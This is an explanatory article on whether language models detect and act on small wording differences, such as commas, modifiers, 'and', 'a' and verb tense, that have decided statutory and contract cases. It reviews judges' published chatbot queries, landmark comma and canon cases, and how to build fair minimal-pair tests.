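# Do language models notice textual differences that courts treat as decisive?

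## What would it mean for a model to miss a decisive difference?

Courts settle many disputes over statutes and contracts by reading the text closely, and now and then the result hangs on a detail as small as a comma. Two versions of a rule about insurance show how:

- A court must read an insurance contract together with any application which is part of the policy.
- A court must read an insurance contract together with any application, which is part of the policy.

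Without the comma, the last six words narrow the class to applications that the parties made part of the policy. With the comma, they describe applications in general, and every application counts. Suppose a builder wrote on his application form that he never installs play equipment, the insurer never made the form part of the policy, and a child then gets hurt on a trampoline the builder installed. The insurer can use the form against him only if the comma is there, in which case he probably loses. A decisive difference is a small change in a legal text that changes, or would change, who wins.

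A large language model, or model for short, is a system that learns from text to predict and produce language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that run on these models, and judges, lawyers and public bodies have begun to ask them what legal texts mean. If a model gives the builder the same answer under both versions, it has missed the comma, even if its explanation is fluent.

### Why a comma can count in law

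American judges usually start from the ordinary meaning of a statute or contract, which is what the text would mean to ordinary speakers of the language. The theory behind this is textualism, which *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes as the US Supreme Court's approach in virtually every statutory case, although the justices hold somewhat different versions of it. Courts take a similar approach to contracts. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, explained that Alabama law requires courts to enforce the unambiguous terms of an insurance contract as written.

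A textualist judge cannot ignore a comma, because the legislature voted on a text with or without it, and ordinary readers use punctuation to work out which words belong together. The judge may well suspect that the drafter never thought about the comma, but textualists put the text ahead of suspicions about intent. That is how a missing comma in a Maine overtime law came to decide *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy*.

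Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish between ambiguity and vagueness. An ambiguous expression has several distinct meanings, and the reader has to pick one. A vague expression has a single meaning with unclear boundaries. Everybody knows what "tall" means, for example, but there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. Disputes over commas are usually about grammatical ambiguity, where each word is clear but it is unclear which words go with which. Whether a trampoline counts as "landscaping" is a question of vagueness. The best-known questions judges have put to chatbots have been about vague terms, so they are less relevant to commas and modifiers than one might expect.

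### How a model gets from a text to an answer

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The model passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's numbers, so "bat" can have different numbers in a sentence about attics than in one about baseball. At the end, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one, so the same question can produce differently worded answers. Many recent models also generate long intermediate reasoning before they give an answer.

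A comma is normally a token of its own, so the model receives the two insurance rules as different inputs. Only an experiment can show whether this difference affects the model's verdict. It plausibly might not, because in most of the text that models learn from, one comma more or less changes nothing, and predictions that give it little weight are nearly always right.

### Three abilities and two failures

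A model needs to do three things to get the builder's case right in both versions, and a careless test can lead us to mistake one for another.

The model has to detect that the texts differ. The simplest test is to show it both versions side by side and ask what has changed. This requires no legal knowledge, and ordinary text-comparison software can do it.

The model must have learned what the difference means in law. We can test this by asking about the rule, such as what a comma before "which" does to the clause that follows. Many style guides and legal textbooks give the answer, and a model can reproduce it without ever applying it.

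The model also has to let the difference change its answer. To check this, a tester gives the model one version of the rule and the builder's facts and asks who wins, then repeats the question with the other version in a fresh conversation. The tester doesn't mention the comma in either conversation. This is the closest of the three tests to real use, because a clerk or claims handler who pastes in a statute will rarely know that its punctuation is the problem.

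Asking a model "does the missing comma matter here?" tells it that the comma is missing, so a good score on that question will overstate how well the model performs when nobody has pointed this out. A wrong verdict is also easy to misread, because it may come from missing the difference, getting the rule wrong, or failing to apply the rule, and each failure needs a different remedy. A model that doesn't notice that the comma is missing might only need an instruction to compare the wording closely. More legal knowledge will not fix a model that explains the rule correctly and then fails to apply it.

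The verdict itself can be wrong in two ways. The model may keep its old answer after a should-change edit, meaning one that makes a different answer legally correct. A party then loses the protection that the drafting gave him. The model may also switch its answer after a should-not-change edit, meaning one that leaves the correct answer the same, such as replacing "the insurer" with "the company" throughout or slightly rewording the question. The outcome then depends on accidents of phrasing. Waldon and colleagues report that extremely subtle variations in a judge's prompt can reverse the result.

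Testers have to look for both failures together, because a model that always finds for the insurer will pass every test where the edit should not change the outcome, and a model that treats any alteration as significant will do very well on tests where it should.

Whether an edit should change the answer is a legal question that grammar does not always settle. The two insurance rules simplify a real Alabama statute that has no comma at the critical point, but the Alabama Supreme Court has read the statute as if every application were part of the policy. In Alabama, then, adding the comma is a should-not-change edit. If a model gives the same answer to both versions, that answer alone does not show whether the model missed the comma or followed the state's case law.

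### What judges have asked chatbots

That statute determined the outcome of *Snell*, the case that brought chatbots into the American debate about interpretation. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap, and he wanted his insurer to defend him in a lawsuit over a child's injury. His policy covered injuries arising from "landscaping" but did not define the word. Judge Kevin Newsom spent hours on the question, found that dictionary definitions differed on what mattered, and had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning. The answer was broad enough to include paths, fences and water features. The answer to a second query, whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, was yes. Google's Bard gave a more equivocal response.

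Newsom described all this in a concurring opinion. AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* quotes him suggesting only that models might supply "additional datapoints" alongside dictionaries, syntactical context and the canons, which are rules of thumb that courts use to choose between readings of a text.

The meaning of "landscaping" did not decide the case. The court was willing to assume that it favoured Snell, but ruled against him because he had answered "No" when the application form asked about building recreational or playground equipment. The form counted because of the Alabama statute. Newsom wrote in a footnote that the lack of a comma before "which is part of the policy" strongly suggested counting only applications that the parties had made part of the contract, but he was bound by the state supreme court's contrary reading. Although the comma might have reopened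 the case, Newsom reported asking the two chatbots about "landscaping" and not about the comma.

Judge Newsom used chatbots again in *United States v. Deleon*, which the Eleventh Circuit (2024) decided that September. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a heavier sentence when a robber "physically restrained" a victim, and Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier. In a separate concurrence, Judge Rosenbaum relied almost entirely on the word "physically". She argued that a pointed gun may keep a cashier where he is, but it does not bind, confine or touch his body. She counted at least five other federal appeals courts that require something more physical than a gun and an order, and four that, like her own, do not. Earlier decisions obliged the panel to uphold the increase, though both she and Newsom thought those decisions were wrong.

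Newsom asked the free versions of three chatbots, running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained". He asked each one ten times, opening a new chat every time. The thirty answers varied in length and in their examples, but he read all of them as sharing a common core of tangible force, whether from a person's body or a device.

That is some evidence of stability under repetition, for models that are now more than two years old. It is no evidence about decisive differences, because the wording never varied. The natural test would have been a minimal pair, two texts identical except for one small difference. The models would be given Deleon's facts with the guideline as it stands, and again with "physically" struck out. If Rosenbaum is right about how much the adverb matters, the verdicts should differ. As Newsom himself pointed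 out, he asked for a definition and not a verdict, so his queries show how the models define the phrase but not whether it would change an outcome.

Judges on the D.C. Court of Appeals used a chatbot for a different purpose in *Ross v United States* (2025). Niya Ross had left her dog in a parked car for an hour and twenty minutes in 98-degree heat, and a trial judge convicted her of cruelty to animals. The majority reversed for lack of evidence that the dog was in danger. Judge Deahl, dissenting, thought the danger was common knowledge and asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in those conditions was harmful. Its answer began with an unequivocal yes. The majority replied in a footnote that it had asked ChatGPT what a used 2002 Dodge Intrepid was worth in 2012. ChatGPT estimated $3,000 to $5,000, but in an earlier case the same court had refused to let a jury infer that such a car was worth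 even $1,000.

Both queries tested general knowledge of the world, not the wording of the cruelty statute. But according to the National Law Review, Deahl also included the criminal standard of proof, "beyond a reasonable doubt", in his questions. ChatGPT's answer for the dog was still yes. Its answer for the car was that the value probably exceeded $1,000, but that certainty to that standard depended on other factors. The legal phrase seems to have affected the answer about the car, though a couple of queries from an exchange in footnotes are weak evidence.

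### Who else uses models to read legal texts

These judges are unusual in having published their prompts. Much judicial use of models is informal and leaves little record. In a student note in the *Southern California Law Review*, Scher (2026) says judges increasingly turn to models for help with statutes and contracts. Waldon and colleagues list judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan who have used chatbots to interpret law, and courts elsewhere that use them for other work, such as those in Buenos Aires that draft rulings with ChatGPT. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, who think models are not yet fit for judges' chambers, describe in *Generative Misinterpretation* how the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky fed entire case files to Claude and asked it for judicial opinions.

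Practising lawyers are paying attention too. In August 2026, *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, in Colorado Lawyer, discussed whether courts can use models to define terms in insurance policies, the question Newsom had raised. In December, Eugene Volokh reported in Reason on *Huffman v. U.S. Steel*, a federal case in Illinois in which a lawyer answered the judge's questions at oral argument by reading out AI output. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel's opinion includes a footnote addressed to any AI agent reading the order.

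Outside the courts, Gur-Arieh and colleagues point to governments piloting tools that parse regulations and give people tailored legal guidance, and to online platforms that rely on models to apply their rules on "hate speech" and "incitement". Their most concrete example is an Iowa school district that had to comply with a state law against library books that depict "sex acts". In 2023, it screened its entire catalogue with ChatGPT instead of having staff review each book. In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look for a word or comma that a model missed. Nobody has that role when a district screens its books with a chatbot, and one misreading of the statute can affect every title in the library.

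## Which commas, modifiers and single words have changed outcomes in court?

Most cases famous for a comma or a single word began as disputes over that detail but were resolved by something else. Anyone who wants to test models on these cases therefore has to read the opinions, because deleting a comma changes the legally correct answer only if the court's reasoning depended on that comma.

### Punctuation

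Maine law requires employers to pay time and a half for hours worked beyond 40 in a week, but it exempts some work with food. When delivery drivers sued Oakhurst Dairy for unpaid overtime in 2014, the exemption covered the "canning, processing, preserving, freezing, drying, marketing, storing, packing for shipment or distribution of" farm produce, meat, fish and perishable foods. The drivers delivered dairy products, which are perishable, but said they did no packing.

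The drivers read "packing for shipment or distribution" as one activity, packing, whether for shipment or for distribution. On that reading, the exemption did not apply to them and Oakhurst owed them overtime. Oakhurst read "distribution" as a separate item on the list, which exempted the drivers because distribution was their job. Judge Barron (2017) began the First Circuit's opinion in *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* with "For want of a comma, we have this case." He explained that a comma after "shipment" would clearly have brought the drivers within the exemption.

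Without the comma, he found good arguments on each side. Oakhurst pointed out that lists normally have "and" or "or" before the last item, and this list would have neither if it ended with "packing". The company also argued that "shipment" and "distribution" mean the same thing, so "packing for shipment or distribution" would be repetitive. Maine's drafting manual told drafters to leave out the comma before the final item of a series.

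The drivers replied that "shipment" means sending goods through an outside carrier, while "distribution" means a company distributing them itself. Every activity that is certainly on the list ends in "-ing", from "canning" to "packing", but "distribution" lacks that ending, as "shipment" does. The drafting manual also warned drafters to be careful when an item in a series has a modifier, as "packing for shipment" does.

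Barron thought that neither the text of the exemption nor its history settled the dispute. A 1961 provision about fish and other aquatic products had mentioned "distributing" as a separate activity, and Oakhurst saw no reason why the legislature would have dropped it four years later. But the drafters of the 1965 exemption had changed the very parts of the old wording that made it clear. Because the missing comma left the exemption ambiguous, the court applied a rule from an earlier Maine case that ambiguous wage-and-hour laws should be read generously, to further their purpose of protecting workers, and the drivers won the appeal.

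Oakhurst settled for $5 million in 2018. By then the Maine legislature had rewritten the list with semicolons between the items, so that it ended "packing for shipment; or distributing". A driver who brought the same claim under the new text would therefore lose.

Oakhurst clearly wins if the comma is present, but the answer is less certain without it. A magistrate judge and a district judge found for Oakhurst even without the comma, and the appeal judges found for the drivers only by relying on a Maine rule that appears nowhere in the exemption. A model that finds for Oakhurst on both versions may have overlooked the comma, or it may have read the list as the first two judges did. A tester can fairly expect the model to find for the drivers on the version without the comma only if the prompt includes the Maine rule.

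Punctuation mattered more in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Ron Pair Enterprises, Inc.* (1989). A creditor with a lien can recover its debt from a particular piece of the debtor's property. If the property is worth more than the debt, the Bankruptcy Code also gives the creditor "interest on such claim, and any reasonable fees, costs, or charges provided for" in the agreement behind the claim. The justices had to decide whether the agreement must provide for the interest too, or only for the fees, costs and charges.

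The creditor was the federal government, which had a lien on Ron Pair's property for $52,277.93 in unpaid taxes, penalties and interest. A tax lien doesn't arise from an agreement, so if interest depended on one, the government would get none for the period after the company filed for bankruptcy.

Five justices ruled for the government. Justice Blackmun wrote that commas set "interest on such claim" apart and that the words "and any" separate it from the fees, costs and charges, so nothing later in the sentence limits the interest. He thought the language and punctuation "cannot be read in any other way" and saw little need to look at the provision's history.

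Justice O'Connor, writing for the four dissenters, reprinted the sentence without the comma after "claim" and concluded that interest would then depend on an agreement. She thought it wrong to let one comma decide so much. She said that every federal appeals court that considered the question before the 1978 Code had refused this kind of interest on tax liens. She also cited decisions going back to 1818 in which judges had belittled punctuation, including one that called it "a most fallible standard". She reminded the majority that the Court had ignored commas before when they conflicted with what Congress meant.

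The question mattered beyond one tax bill because builders and people who have won lawsuits can also hold liens that the debtor never agreed to, and any interest they collect leaves less for the remaining creditors.

*Ron Pair* is about as close as courts come to letting punctuation settle a case, but even there the Court also relied on the words "and any". To illustrate how Congress might have tied interest to an agreement, Justice Blackmun borrowed another court's sentence, which removed both the comma and "any" and changed "and" to "or". Only the dissenters said what deleting the comma alone would do. A tester who treats that deletion as an edit that should change a model's answer is therefore relying on the four dissenting justices.

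A comma initially decided the Canadian dispute between Rogers and Aliant, but it lost its importance within thirteen months. In 2002, the cable company Rogers agreed to rent space on utility poles in New Brunswick from Aliant, a telephone company, for $9.60 per pole per year. The contract was to run for five years "and thereafter for successive five (5) year terms, unless and until terminated by" one year's written notice from either party. In January 2005, Aliant gave a year's notice, which would end the contract sixteen months before its first term was up.

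Rogers said notice could take effect only at the end of a five-year term, since otherwise there was no point in agreeing on five years. Aliant said either party could give notice at any time. The federal telecoms regulator, the CRTC, agreed with Aliant. It found that the comma before "unless" made the words about notice apply to the first five years as well as to the renewals, and it called the clause "clear and unambiguous" (CRTC, 2006).

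Many of the poles belonged to NB Power, an electricity company that had begun charging Rogers $18.91 per pole, a rate due to rise to $28.05. Newspapers called the comma the "million-dollar comma", but Mondaq's *The Comma Case Redux* put the real sum at about $700,000, the same figure a Rogers executive gave to Cartt.ca, a Canadian trade publication.

Rogers asked the CRTC to reconsider and produced the French version of the standard contract, under which the agreement renews automatically unless a party gives written notice "un an avant l'expiration du contrat" (a year before the contract expires). The CRTC had approved the standard contract in both languages in 2000 and regarded the two versions as equally authoritative. The French had only one possible meaning, which matched one of the two possible readings of the English, so the CRTC (2007) followed the French and reversed its decision.

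Aliant objected that the parties had signed the English text, but the regulator answered that it was interpreting its own order, which had imposed the contract's terms in both languages. The regulator did not decide the punctuation question, including Rogers's argument that the supposed rule about commas did not exist.

Rogers won the dispute over the clause but gained little from it. In the same decision, the CRTC held that it had no authority over obligations concerning NB Power's poles. After Rogers applied twice more, the CRTC (2009) confirmed that Aliant's obligations concerning those poles had ended in 2004, when NB Power withdrew Aliant's right to grant access to them.

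In a test based on this dispute, the correct answer depends on how much text the model is given. The same institution read the same English sentence, comma included, as unambiguous in 2006 and as open to two readings in 2007. A model given only the English clause lacks the evidence that decided the dispute. If the tester also supplies the French clause, removing the English comma should not change the model's answer.

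### The reach of a modifier

Avondale Lockhart pleaded guilty to possessing child pornography. The sentencing guidelines suggested 78 to 97 months in prison, but federal law requires at least ten years if the offender has a previous state conviction for "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor ...". Lockhart had been convicted in New York of sexually abusing his girlfriend, who was 53.

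Federal law sets a ten-year minimum sentence for possessing child pornography if the defendant has an earlier state conviction relating to "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor ...". Avondale Lockhart had an earlier conviction for sexually abusing an adult, which would count only if "involving a minor or ward" applied to "abusive sexual conduct" and not to all three offences. In 2016 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two. Justice Sotomayor's majority opinion relied on the last-antecedent rule, under which a modifier at the end of a list normally applies only to the nearest item.

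She thought the context confirmed this reading. The federal chapter on sexual offences includes the headings "Aggravated sexual abuse", "Sexual abuse" and "Sexual abuse of a minor or ward", and the list of state offences follows almost the same wording in the same order. She reasoned that Congress had probably used the chapter as a model, and only the third of those headings mentions minors or wards. She also argued that if all three state offences involved minors or wards, "abusive sexual conduct" would cover everything and make the other two items redundant.

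Justice Kagan's dissent in *Lockhart v. United States* (2016) relied on the series-qualifier canon, under which a modifier attached to a parallel list normally applies to every item. For example, someone who hopes to meet "an actor, director, or producer involved with the new Star Wars movie" does not want to meet an actor from some other film. She pointed to a Senate report that had summarised the state offences as "any State child abuse law". The federal chapter had a fourth offence that the state list left out, so she doubted that Congress had copied the list from that chapter. She added that the majority's reading, like hers, made part of the list redundant, because aggravated sexual abuse is always sexual abuse.

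The two justices disagreed even about an invented sentence. Sotomayor imagined a friend who asks for "tart lemons, sour lemons, or sour fruit from Mexico", and thought it would be excusable to bring back lemons from California. Kagan had no doubt that the friend wanted everything from Mexico.

Five years later, in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), Sotomayor wrote another opinion about a modifier at the end of a list, and this time it applied to the whole list. Noah Duguid kept getting texts warning that someone had tried to open his Facebook account, although he had never had one. He sued under a 1991 law against robocalls, which restricts the use of "autodialers" to call or text cellphones and carries a penalty of up to $1,500 per call.

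The law defines an autodialer as equipment that can "store or produce telephone numbers to be called ...". Facebook's system stored numbers but did not generate them. Duguid argued that the phrase after the comma applies only to "produce", because storing numbers with a number generator makes no sense. Facebook argued that it applies to both verbs.

Every justice voted for Facebook. Shanor recounts in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* that Sotomayor took the series-qualifier canon from a book by Justice Scalia and Bryan Garner, Duguid's own lawyer. She also worried that, because practically every modern cellphone can store and dial numbers, Duguid's reading could expose ordinary people to penalties for using speed dial or sending an automatic reply.

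The two similar-looking lists differ in grammar. "Store" and "produce" share a single object, "telephone numbers to be called", so a phrase that follows the object is hard to attach to only one of the verbs. Lockhart's list consists of three complete noun phrases, each of which makes sense without the modifier. The robocall law also has a comma before the modifier, which the sentencing law lacks. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid*, a law firm's summary, lists the comma among the Court's reasons and adds that it would be "odd" to apply the modifier to only part of such a compact clause.

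The surrounding law mattered too, and in each case the majority thought it supported the same reading as the canon, so it is hard to tell how much the grammar contributed. Adding a comma before "involving a minor or ward" would not remove the parallel with the federal chapter, and deleting the comma from the robocall law would not remove the concern about cellphone owners. A tester therefore can't assume in either case that changing the punctuation would change the winner.

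Repeating the modifier is a safer choice for an edit that should change the outcome. If Congress had written "involving a minor or ward" after each of the three offences, Lockhart's conviction for abusing an adult could not have counted, whichever canon the judges preferred.

Justice Alito agreed with the result in *Duguid* but objected to calling the series-qualifier canon a rule of grammar. He wrote that canons are useful as far as they describe how people use English, and that treating them as rules would encourage lower courts to reduce interpretation to "a series of if-then computations". His warning also applies to writing an answer key by using one canon for every list.

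### Single words

Federal drug laws often set a minimum prison term, and a provision known as the safety valve lets judges go below it if the defendant meets five criteria. One concerns his record. The sentencing guidelines assign points to earlier convictions, with more points for longer sentences. To qualify, the defendant must be someone who "does not have":

- (A) more than four points, leaving aside one-point offences;
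- (B) a three-point offence; and
- (C) a two-point violent offence.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024) was about the "and" before (C). Mark Pulsifer faced at least 15 years for distributing methamphetamine. He had two three-point offences, and so six points, but no two-point violent offence. He argued that "and" makes a defendant ineligible only if all three items apply. The government argued that any one of them is enough. Four federal appeals courts had agreed with the government and three with Pulsifer.

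The government won by six votes to three. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, accepted that English grammar allows both readings and compared the choice to deciding where the brackets go in a sum. The case was decided on the ground that Pulsifer's reading would make (A) redundant, since anybody who has a three-point offence and a two-point violent offence has five points, which is more than four. Courthouse News Service quotes her on what a Congress that agreed with Pulsifer would have written: "It would then have enacted: B and C."

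Pulsifer replied that a defendant might have both a three-point offence and a violent two-point offence on his record and still have four points or fewer, because the guidelines give no points for some old or foreign convictions. The majority rejected this argument. It also thought his reading fitted poorly with the purpose of looking at a defendant's record. Under that reading, a man with several violent three-point offences could qualify because he had no two-point offence, while a man with one three-point offence and one violent two-point offence could not.

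Mann's *Supreme Court limits "safety valve" in federal sentencing law* describes the Court as sharply divided, and a later case shows how much the dispute could affect a defendant's sentence. A judge in Florida had found Navorias Sapp eligible for the safety valve and sentenced him to 84 months for a methamphetamine offence. In November 2024 the Eleventh Circuit applied *Pulsifer* and held that this was an error. The statutory minimum was 15 years, more than twice the sentence he had received.

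After *Pulsifer*, replacing "and" with "or" is a should-not-change edit, though testers could easily mistake it for a should-change edit because logic textbooks treat the words as opposites. Someone who "does not have A, B, or C" has none of the three, and the Court read the version with "and" the same way. To make Pulsifer eligible, the tester would have to write something like "does not have all of the following".

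The word "a" more plausibly decided *Niz-Chavez v. Garland* (2021). Some immigrants facing deportation can ask to stay if they have been in the United States continuously for ten years. Time stops counting toward the ten years when the government serves "a notice to appear", which must contain specified information, including the charges and the time and place of the hearing. Agusto Niz-Chavez arrived from Guatemala in 2005. In 2013 the government sent him one document with the charges and, two months later, another with the time and place.

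He could ask to stay only if the law required "a notice to appear" to be a single document. If the two documents together counted as one, the clock had stopped at about eight years, which was too soon.

Six justices ruled for him. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that people use "a" with something countable to mean one whole thing, and that a person who buys "a car" does not expect the wheels to arrive a week after the chassis. Justice Kavanaugh replied for the dissenters that some things do come in instalments, such as a job application whose parts arrive separately. Gorsuch conceded that "a" does not always require a single delivery. The word was his starting point and probably his best argument, but he also relied on the rest of the immigration statute and on its history.

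In *Hewitt v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court divided over the tense of a verb. A 2018 reform had shortened the mandatory sentences for people convicted of several gun offences in one trial. For those with no earlier conviction of that kind, the minimum added by each count after the first fell from 25 years to as little as five. The reform also covered older crimes if a sentence "has not been imposed" by the day it became law. The defendants had been sentenced before that day, but a court later threw out their sentences, and they needed new ones.

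The justices voted five to four to give them the benefit of the reform. Justice Jackson's opinion relied on the present perfect tense. She read "has been imposed" as describing something that still holds, and a sentence that a court has thrown out no longer does. Justice Alito, dissenting, read the phrase as referring to a historical fact, and argued that the trial court had imposed sentences before the reform regardless of what happened later.

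Jackson's reading also drew on the background legal principle that a sentence a court has vacated is treated as if it had never existed. If the wording had been "was not imposed" instead of "has not been imposed", the defendants would have had a weaker case, but they could still have relied on that principle.

Courts can read contracts even less literally. In *Bonnot v. Congress of Independent Unions* (1964), the Eighth Circuit interpreted a labour agreement under which either side "may" request arbitration. An employer with a complaint against the union thought that the word left him free to go to court instead. The judges held that "may" only let him choose between taking his complaint to arbitration and dropping it.

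In a clause like Bonnot's, changing "may" to "shall" makes no difference to a party who wants to press a claim, though most readers would expect it to turn an option into a duty. A model that gives the same verdict for both words would be right.

In the table, the last column gives the reason that decided each case and says where the small feature was not enough.

| Case | Feature | Text | Result | Deciding reason |
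|---|---|---|---|---|
| *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017) | Missing comma | "packing for shipment or distribution" | Drivers outside the exemption and able to claim overtime | Purpose of the overtime law; the missing comma only opened the ambiguity |
| *United States v. Ron Pair* (1989) | Comma | "interest on such claim, and any reasonable fees" | Government gets interest without an agreement | Punctuation, together with "and any" |
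| Rogers and Aliant (2006) | Comma | "year terms, unless and until terminated" | Notice possible at any time | Supposed rule about the comma |
| Rogers and Aliant (2007) | Same comma | Same English clause, read with the French | Notice only for the end of a term | Unambiguous French text; comma left undecided |
| *Lockhart v. United States* (2016) | Reach of a modifier | "involving a minor or ward" | Ten-year minimum applies | Last-antecedent rule, confirmed by federal headings |
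| *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) | Reach of a modifier | "using a random or sequential number generator" | Facebook's system is not an autodialer | Series-qualifier canon, with the comma and the effect on cellphones |
| *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024) | "and" | "does not have" A, B, and C | Any one item rules out relief | Item A would otherwise be redundant; grammar allowed both readings |
| *Niz-Chavez v. Garland* (2021) | "a" | "a notice to appear" | One complete document needed to stop the clock | Ordinary use of "a", supported by the statute's structure and history |
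| *Hewitt v. United States* (2025) | Verb tense | "has not been imposed" | Shorter minimum sentences apply | Present perfect, with the legal effect of throwing out a sentence |
| *Bonnot v. Congress of Independent Unions* (1964) | "may" | Either side "may" request arbitration | Employer must arbitrate or drop the claim | Purpose of the arbitration clause, against the usual sense of "may" |

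## What rules do courts apply, and do readers agree on the result?

In *Lockhart*, the majority and the dissent each relied on a canon. Seven canons concern small differences in wording that a model might miss. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Canon | What it presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Last-antecedent rule | A modifier at the end of a list applies only to the nearest item | "No cats or dogs over ten kilos" bans every cat |
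| Series-qualifier canon | A modifier attached to a parallel list applies to every item | "No cats or dogs over ten kilos" allows a small cat |
| Punctuation | Punctuation is evidence of meaning | "Staff who drive may claim expenses" covers drivers; "Staff, who drive, may claim expenses" covers all staff |
| Mandatory and permissive verbs | "Shall" imposes a duty and "may" gives a choice | A landlord who "may" repaint can leave the walls alone |
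| Conjunctive and disjunctive lists | "And" requires every item and "or" requires only one | An applicant who needs "a degree and a licence" needs both |
| Change of term | A different word has a different meaning | If a lease requires "written notice" to renew but only "notice" of a leak, the tenant can report the leak by phone |
| Reading against the drafter | An ambiguous contract term favours the party who did not write it | An insurer whose policy covers "jewellery and watches kept in a safe" must pay for a ring that a thief took from a drawer |

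Courts drop each of these presumptions when the context supports a different reading. *Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez, 2025) collects cases that follow the presumptions and cases that depart from them. In *Lopez v. Davis*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a law under which the Bureau of Prisons "may" shorten a sentence left the choice to the Bureau. But when a lease provided that a shop's tenant "shall, at its election and at its expense" rebuild after a loss, the Eleventh Circuit read "shall" as "may". An Arkansas court read "and" in a lease as requiring both of two conditions. Alabama's highest court, however, read "or" in "a mother or father" as "and", because any other reading would "defy common sense".

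Courts used to say that punctuation marks "are no part of an act", and felt free to repunctuate a statute. They now more often treat punctuation as part of the text. For example, bankruptcy law does not cancel debts "for fraud or defalcation while acting in a fiduciary capacity, embezzlement or larceny". In 2020 a bankruptcy court relied on the comma after "capacity" to hold that an embezzler still owes the money even if he was never a trustee or other fiduciary.

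A tester who replaces "the insurer" with "the company" in only one clause of a policy, instead of throughout, can accidentally give a lawyer grounds to argue under the change-of-term canon that "the company" must be somebody else. The argument is often weak, since drafters also vary their words for style.

To interpret a clause against its drafter, a court must know who wrote it, which the clause itself may not show. Courts usually turn to this rule late, when other tools have left the contract ambiguous, and they apply it readily against insurers.

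### How strong is the last-antecedent rule?

Courts do not even agree on how to state the last-antecedent rule. Kimble (2014), in *The Doctrine of the Last Antecedent, the Example in Barnhart*, compares four versions:

- Justice Scalia and Bryan Garner, in their book on interpretation, write that a modifier "generally" refers to the nearest "reasonable" antecedent.
- The Supreme Court, in *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003), held that it should "ordinarily" apply only to the nearest item.
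- Sutherland's treatise on statutes, which many courts quote, has it apply "solely" to the last antecedent "where no contrary intention appears".
- A Michigan court also used "solely", unless something in the statute "requires a different interpretation".

Under the first version, a judge can skip the nearest item because the modifier makes little sense there, while under the Michigan version the judge needs something in the statute that forces a different reading. Kimble concedes that he may be splitting hairs and that finding out whether the wording affects results would take much more research. Still, anyone who includes the rule in a prompt has to pick a version, and in a close case that choice could decide which answer is right.

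Courts seldom rely on the rule alone. In early 2014, Kimble's research assistant read the 25 most recent federal and 25 most recent state decisions that mentioned it. Eleven mentioned it only in passing. In the other 39, courts confined the modifier to the last item 28 times and extended it further back 11 times. Only one of the 28 decisions rested on the rule alone, and four more treated it as the main reason. The sample is small and twelve years old, but *Lockhart* fits the pattern, since the majority also relied on the headings of a related chapter.

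### What happens when two canons conflict?

The rules courts apply can conflict. The last-antecedent rule and the series-qualifier canon both apply to the pet rule in the table, "No cats or dogs over ten kilos", but they lead to opposite answers on whether a small cat is allowed.

Federal courts faced the same conflict over a law that requires child pornography offenders to compensate their victims. The law lists medical care, therapy, lost income and other costs, and ends with "any other losses" that the victim suffered "as a proximate result of the offense". Proximate cause is a legal limit that excludes remote consequences. The Fifth Circuit used the last-antecedent rule to apply that limit only to the "other losses". Ten other federal appeals courts applied the limit to the whole list.

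Judge Posner, writing for one of the ten courts, admitted that the two canons contradict each other and that "we don't know how to choose between them". He instead asked why Congress would limit the unlisted losses but not the very similar listed ones, and found no rational basis for doing so. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014) the Supreme Court sided with the ten. It cited canons against the last-antecedent rule, but also reasoned that proximate cause is a standard requirement in criminal and injury law.

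Kimble tested a simpler sentence on people. In *Barnhart*, Scalia imagined parents who warn their son that he will be punished if he should "throw a party or engage in any other activity that damages the house". Scalia thought a son who threw a harmless party could hardly escape punishment. Kimble asked twelve colleagues who teach legal writing whether the son would be punished, and they could answer yes, no or unclear. Four said yes and eight said it was unclear. When Kimble asked them to suppose that the parents cared only about damage, four of those eight decided the son would not be punished.

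A critic of the rule ran this informal poll, and the option "unclear" may have prompted people to look for an ambiguity. But ten of the twelve had thought of the last-antecedent rule before voting, so forgetting the rule can't explain most of the "unclear" votes.

### Does a comma carry a modifier back through the list?

Sutherland's treatise makes an exception to the last-antecedent rule when a comma comes before the modifier, because the comma is evidence that the modifier applies to every item. The Second Circuit illustrated this in 2013 with a sentence about a basketball team that has a tall centre, a huge forward and two large guards "who do spectacular dunks". The court thought that all four players dunk if there is a comma before "who", but only the guards do if there isn't.

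The idea makes some sense, because a comma separates the modifier from the last item and may encourage a reader to look further back. But a comma before "who" also commonly marks incidental information, so the clause could equally be an aside saying that the guards do spectacular dunks. Kimble suspects that the difference would be less clear to someone who saw only one version. This matters for testing models because a minimal pair can look decisive to the person who wrote it and can compare both texts, while the model receives one text at a time.

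Often the meaning of the passage settles the question anyway. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". If the last comma were deleted, no court would conclude that "without due process of law" applied only to property and that states could therefore never imprison anyone.

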